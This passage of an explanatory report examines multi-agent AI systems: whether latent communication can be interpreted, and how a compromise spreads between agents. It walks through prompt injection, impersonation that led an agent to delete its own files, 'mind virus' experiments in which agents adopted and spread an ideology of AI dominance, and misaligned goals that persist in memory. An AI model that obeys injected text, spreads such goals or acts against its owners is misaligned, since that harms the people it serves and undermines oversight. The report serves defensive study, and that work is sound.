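The paper's largest accuracy gain for LatentMAS, 14.6%, is over a single model. Most of that gain comes from using a team, since LatentMAS has only a small and uneven advantage over teams that communicate in text. On one set of 30 competition problems, a gain of 3.4 points amounted to one more correct answer. The gains in speed are much clearer. The reduction in tokens overstates the reduction in computation, because latent thoughts take computation but don't count as tokens. All the models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

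In LatentMAS, agents work together without the text messages that would let people follow what the group did. Someone reading a text-based chain could find the point where the critic accepted the planner's mistake, but with LatentMAS they can read only the question, each agent's instructions and the final answer.

The chain is also almost a single agent under the definition used here. The second agent receives a cache covering everything the first agent read, so the two no longer have separate contexts. To explain the group's answer, a researcher has to explain one long calculation inside a model, so the argument that groups are easier to understand no longer applies.

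### Translating and probing internal states

Zou and colleagues included a "debug mode" that converts latent thoughts into readable text. They also compared latent thoughts on 300 medical questions with the words that text-based teams wrote, and found that both occupied nearly the same region of the model's numerical space. This suggests that the latent thoughts and the words have related meanings, but it doesn't show what any particular latent thought means.

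A translation may also leave out a great deal. Zou and colleagues prove that, if a hidden state combines $d$ independent features that can each take three values, expressing it fully in text takes at least

$$\frac{d\,\log 3}{\log |V|}$$

tokens, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this is about 377 tokens per state, or some 15,000 tokens for 40 latent thoughts. The figure describes how much a state could hold, and a real state may hold much less. Still, a one-sentence translation could be accurate and omit the part that mattered.

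A fluent translation can also be wrong. Suppose the debug mode translates one agent's state as "the depot can charge forty buses". A researcher could change the state so that the translation becomes "thirty buses" and check whether the next agent plans for thirty. If it still plans for forty, the translation has missed the information that the next agent uses.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled internal states to detect one specific piece of information, which avoids the need for translation. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of small models as they read the logs of failed teams. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe found the step where the mistake occurred in 47.6% of short logs, while the best method of asking the model directly found it in 14.3%. This suggests that a model's internal states sometimes contain information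 about the mistake that its answer leaves out.

The researchers also tried to get this information into the model's answer. Some parts of the model, which they call locator heads, focus on the faulty step, and others, called writer heads, strongly influence the answer. The researchers passed the locator heads' majority choice to the writer heads while the model was answering. This method, called grafting, raised the same model's score to 30.2%. Probes and grafting have some advantage in the comparison with ordinary questions, because they learn from labelled failures and the questions did not use any.

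Like ReCast, these tools examine a model that reads the log afterwards rather than the agents that did the work. They can therefore be used when the agents' internal states are unavailable, but they are limited to what the log contains. A probe on the cache that one agent passes to another could test for something the agents never wrote down, such as whether the first agent had noticed a safety problem. The probe would need labelled examples of that problem, so it could not reveal a kind of problem that nobody had thought to look for. It would also need access to the model's internals, which a company does not have for other companies' agents.

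## Security: how one compromised agent affects the others

Security is protection against an adversary, someone who wants a system to do something its owners would not allow. Suppose the price agent gives the editor a wrong figure for the bus report. The report looks the same whatever the cause, but the council has a reliability problem if the agent misread a table and a security problem if a bus maker planted the figure on a web page for agents to find.

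Attacks differ from accidental failures because an attacker can choose the circumstances. An agent may mishandle only one page in a thousand in ordinary use, but an attacker who discovers what causes the mistake can cause it every time. Failure rates from ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will perform under attack. Errors also spread through teams of agents without an attacker, and agents can do harm that no outsider caused. The attack on Hugging Face was a security breach for that company but a failure of control for OpenAI, because nobody outside OpenAI had manipulated its agents.

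### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text in an agent's input that the agent mistakes for an instruction to follow. It can arrive in a web page, an email, a shared file or a picture. An ordinary program can usually keep its commands separate from the data it processes. A language model receives both as tokens in the same context, and only its training inclines it to treat some as commands and others as data. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. Better training can make attacks succeed less often, but developers still have to plan for some to succeed.

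### Why groups are more exposed

A group of agents has more places where hostile text can enter than a single agent does. If each of ten agents has an independent 2% chance per day of reading text that manipulates it, the chance that at least one is manipulated on a given day is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%.

Once one agent is compromised, the others tend to trust it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), explains that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. A model therefore tends to treat a request from another agent as legitimate. Suppose the price agent reads a hostile sentence on a bus maker's website and includes its content in a summary, which the editor turns into an assignment for the grid agent. The grid agent then receives that content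 as an instruction from its own orchestrator, with no sign that it came from a website.

The agents' permissions also combine. Suppose one agent can read the web but not the council's private records, another can read the records but not contact anyone outside, and a third can send email. Together they could leak the records, though none of them could do so alone. In one version of this problem, which security engineers call the *confused deputy*, an agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies. An attacker can also divide a harmful job so that no single agent can recognise its purpose, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

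Running agents on similar models adds another weakness, because the same input can defeat all of them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "monoculture collapse" and lists it among six ways a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls them all. The report does not analyse deliberate attacks, but an attacker would have reason to exploit a weakness that all the agents share.

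### A simple spreading model

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, let $k$ be the number of others that a compromised agent reaches and $p$ the chance that it compromises each one. The average number of new cases is then

$$R = kp$$

If a compromised agent reaches four others and has a 0.3 chance of compromising each, it causes 1.2 new cases on average, and the problem can grow. At a chance of 0.2, it causes 0.8, so each round of spread is smaller than the last. The expected total, including the first case, is

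$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

A small reduction in $p$ can therefore turn an outbreak that may spread without limit into one that ends after about five cases on average. Even when $R$ is 1.2, about 60% of outbreaks in a very large population of agents would die out, because the first few compromised agents happen to compromise no others.

The arrangement of the group determines $k$:

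| Arrangement | Agents reached | Chance for each | New cases on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, each agent writing to the next | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Four contacts each | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Group chat of ten | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Shared memory with 30 readers | 30 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

Shared memory is a security risk even when a malicious entry is unlikely to compromise any one agent that reads it, because many agents read it. The entry also reaches agents that start work later, and it can compromise an agent again after someone has cleaned and restarted it.

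In a team with an orchestrator, which agent is compromised first matters more than the average number of further compromises. Suppose ten sub-agents communicate only with the orchestrator, and a compromised agent has a 0.2 chance of compromising each agent it communicates with. A compromised sub-agent leads to an average of 0.56 further compromises, because the attack can reach the other sub-agents only through the orchestrator. A compromised orchestrator leads to an average of two, so it deserves the most protection.

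When agents share an underlying model, an attack can compromise the same number of them on average but be much more likely to compromise all of them. Suppose a compromised agent is in contact with four others, each with a 30% chance of being vulnerable. If those chances are independent, the attack compromises all four less than 1% of the time. If the four are identical copies, and the attack works on either all of them or none, it compromises all four 30% of the time. The average is 1.2 newly compromised agents in both cases. It would fall to 0.6 if two of the four ran on a model that was immune.

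### Where the model misleads

In the model, every agent is either compromised or not, but influence can be a matter of degree. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral agents discussed topics such as immigration, vaccines and climate with biased ones. The more biased agents there were, the more closely the neutral agents' written justifications resembled theirs, with no sudden jump. An agent may also resist one compromised peer but give way to three, in which case $p$ rises as the outbreak grows.

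An attack can also become less likely to spread as it passes from agent to agent, because agents restate what they receive and may lose the part that made it spread. In a small group, compromised agents soon have no others left to reach. A sparse topology does not guarantee safety, however. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that bias built up in every topology it tested, and that a single neutral-seeming sentence could start a cascade.

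Most importantly, the number of compromised agents is a poor measure of the damage. One compromised agent with access to the council's bank account can do more harm than fifty that can only search for bus prices. An $R$ below 1 means that spread is limited, but it does not prevent the first compromise.

### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

Shapira and colleagues studied such attacks in practice by setting up six agents on separate virtual machines, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, memory files and access to the chat service Discord, and could edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

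In one test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID did not match the owner's and refused to cooperate. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the false identity. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files and let the researcher reassign administrative access. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one found this weakness, so a series of failed attacks is limited evidence of safety.

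In another attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt rules from an outside document that the researcher could still edit, and later added harmful rules to it. The agent removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the document to a second agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible route to an agent they had never approached. Shapira and colleagues don't report that the second agent obeyed the rules, so the case shows only how an attack could spread.

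Many attacks failed. An agent refused to post a disguised message meant to manipulate other agents, and it resisted more than 14 variations of another attack that relied on a claim of special authority. Communication also helped agents defend themselves. After one agent complied with a researcher's suspicious request, another that had refused the same request warned it, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

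Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. Two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account. They correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking that same account to confirm its identity, and then took each other's agreement as support. If the account had really been stolen, the thief would have given the same answer.

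These case studies can't provide a value for $p$, but even one is enough to show that agents with broad permissions can fail in these ways. Some of the failures came from unusually permissive settings, and a developer could prevent those without a better model.

### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

The best evidence on actual rates of spread comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which defines a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, had a language model repeatedly rewrite candidate messages and kept the versions that spread best.

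In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One carried the virus and could send only private messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the idea. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread on most models. The idea that AI systems should dominate people spread on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could reach only one other, few of the rest adopted the idea, because the second transmission usually failed.

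Some infected teams abandoned their work. Agents wrote the ideology into shared files and discussed isolating colleagues that had not adopted it. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent a command to the service that manages its cloud machine.

The second experiment tested whether a virus could survive a long chain of brief meetings. In each meeting, two agents took ten turns each, and then the researchers erased their contexts, so the virus could persist only in files. Each of the four viruses made agents carry out an action, from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread through the chain at fairly steady rates, partly because they included instructions to copy the message word for word.

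The most important factor was where an agent stored the virus. Each agent had an editable file that the harness inserted into its instructions at the start of every session. An agent with the virus in that file infected the next agent 55% of the time. When the virus was in an ordinary file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent did not pass it on. In the spreading model, an agent needs two contacts for $R$ to exceed 1 if the virus is in the inserted file, and six if it is in an ordinary file.

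More capable models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again immune. The first agent removed the virus from its instructions and warned the other. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted the harmful ideology, was about as susceptible to the action viruses as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can therefore reject an openly harmful idea and still pass on a harmful action that appears useful.

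Idle agents were the easiest to infect. Agents with tasks spread the virus less, mainly because the work distracted them from passing it on, which is not a reliable defence. Adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions stopped the spread almost completely. The warning still worked against new viruses that the researchers developed specifically to overcome it. Warned agents also sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the virus, a kind of recovery that the simple model leaves out.

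Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited, and Anderson describes the risk as currently easy to mitigate. Their viruses failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more distrustful and other posts diluted the message. The researchers also found several attempts to spread viruses on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, but no evidence that any was very successful.

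That conclusion depends on conditions that could change. The researchers optimised their viruses mainly for two susceptible models, and a better-funded attacker might search for viruses more effectively. Attackers today often don't need a virus to spread, because compromising one agent gives them access to the machine the whole team shares. If companies give agents separate machines and permissions, spreading between agents may become the only way to reach the most valuable ones. A large outbreak would also be hard to clean up, since any remaining infected agent could infect the others again.

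### Memory that outlasts the agent

Removing a bad instruction from one place may not stop it from spreading. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that wrote misaligned goals into memory, from which later agents inherited them. Every frontier model in the study could pass on such goals. The goals persisted through 100 unrelated sessions, and some spread through ordinary files when the researchers removed the memory.

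Having Claude Opus audit the memory reduced the rate of spread from 71% to 34%, and removing the memory reduced it to 11%. If each affected agent left notes for four others and these rates applied every time, $R$ would be about 2.8 with no defence, 1.4 with the auditor and 0.4 without memory. The auditor would slow the spread but not stop it, because $R$ would still be above 1. Removing the memory would stop it, but agents would lose a feature that long projects depend on.

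### A bias that no message mentions

A filter or a warning can work only if the messages contain something to recognise. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of influence that leaves no obvious sign in them. A language model can associate an arbitrary number with an unrelated concept. For example, instructing one small model to love a particular three-digit number made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

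The researchers gave such instructions to the first of six agents in a chain, in which each agent wrote to the next. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent for its favourite animal. With the ten numbers most strongly associated with lions, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as the model normally did, and the sixth agent named it 3.1 times as often.

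These figures exaggerate the hidden effect because conversations about random numbers also changed the answers. Compared with those conversations, the increase was about 20-fold for the first agent and 2-fold for the sixth. Across ten animals, the difference was statistically significant in nearly all cases for the first three agents, but for only three animals at the sixth agent.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers that made the model slightly more truthful with numbers that made it less so. The average difference in accuracy was 1.0 percentage points for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Openly telling the model to give misaligned answers lowered its accuracy by about 15 points.

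At present, this attack is weak but hard to detect. It required control over the first agent's instructions, and the researchers tested only small models. The associations are specific to each model, so an agent running on a different one may repeat the number without acquiring the bias. This gives teams a reason to mix models, even though mixing them often does little to reduce ordinary errors.

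### Noticing a lying source

A compromised agent may simply send false information that contains no instruction or hidden signal. In Anthropic's test with one lying scout among four, Mythos 5 coped much better than the Sonnet models. Anthropic also compared the models with two simple rules. One gave every report equal weight, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it.

Newer models generally came closer to the second rule. But a real attacker would probably be harder to catch than the lying scout, because an attacker could tell the truth until the most important decision, or compromise two scouts so that they confirmed each other.

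Anthropic notes that every model it tested could recognise in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but the models did not tend to act on this without prompting. This fits the success of the short warning in the virus experiments, and suggests that some failures occur because agents do not check, even though they could.

### Defences and what they cost

The most dependable defence is to limit what a compromised agent can do. Under the principle of *least permission*, each agent has only the access its task requires. The price agent can search the web but can't read private records or send email. When one agent delegates work to another, Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the permissions at each step and checking authority again before every sensitive action. This prevents a confused deputy from treating another agent's request as proof of permission. These limits add setup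 work and delay, and agents will sometimes get stuck because they lack a tool nobody foresaw they would need.

*Authenticated senders* have an identity that the receiving system can verify, for example with a cryptographic signature. This would have stopped the researcher who used the owner's display name. But a message with a valid signature can still be unsafe to obey, because a compromised price agent's false reports would carry one too. Authentication also helps investigators trace the damage afterwards.

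Developers can also restrict what messages contain. If the editor accepts only a bus model, a price and a date from the price agent, a message has little room for a hostile instruction. But this restriction also blocks useful warnings, such as a note that the offer excludes batteries.

Giving each agent a separate environment keeps an attacker who controls one agent from changing another's files or instructions. The virus experiments suggest that any file the harness inserts into an agent's instructions needs special protection. If agents can't edit that file, an attack has to rely on less effective routes, but the agents also can't use it to record lessons from their work. Separation also reduces the sharing that made teams effective on long tasks. A compromise is to let agents read common findings while requiring a check before anyone adds to them.

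Using different models for different agents makes it less likely that one attack works on all of them. Anderson recommends running monitors on models from a different family than the agents they watch. But a false claim can still spread from one model to another. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment, with no attacker involved, in which agents from several companies spent four days searching for a contact list that one of them had invented, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A mixed team is also more work to test, and an attacker may get in through its most vulnerable model.

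Human approval at set points can stop an attack before an agent does something irreversible, such as making a payment or deleting records. This works only if reviewers have time to examine the requests. If ten agents each ask for approval every ten minutes, a single reviewer has one minute per request and no breaks. Reid and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers start approving by reflex. They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload, letting software handle low-risk actions that can be undone, and inserting known errors to check whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent and reverse its actions.

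A warning in the instructions is much easier to add than any of these, and in the virus experiments it worked better than most defences. But it is only more text in the context, and the experiments tested it against one kind of attack, so it makes sense as an addition to limited permissions, not as a replacement.

### Who can put the defences in place

A developer can apply all of these measures when one organisation runs every agent. Reid and colleagues describe two harder cases. When several organisations share a platform, they have to agree on common rules for identity and permissions, and none can inspect the others' agents. In open environments, no such rules exist, so an agent has to verify every counterparty before trusting it.

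Official guidance from 2026 is most developed for individual agents. Reid and colleagues refer organisations to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and to Singapore's framework for governing AI agents. They treat both as a starting point and say organisations must add controls for interactions between agents. According to Shapira and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST announced an AI agent initiative in February 2026 that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. Common identity standards would help most where agents from several organisations interact, because no single organisation can impose such standards.

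Companies may reach that point without planning to. In Reid and colleagues' consultations with industry, few organisations had deliberately connected agents across parts of their business. But a customer can use a personal agent to contact a company's service agent, and the company may assume it is dealing with a person. Its supposedly closed system then includes an agent it does not control, whose messages may contain instructions that neither the company nor the customer wrote.
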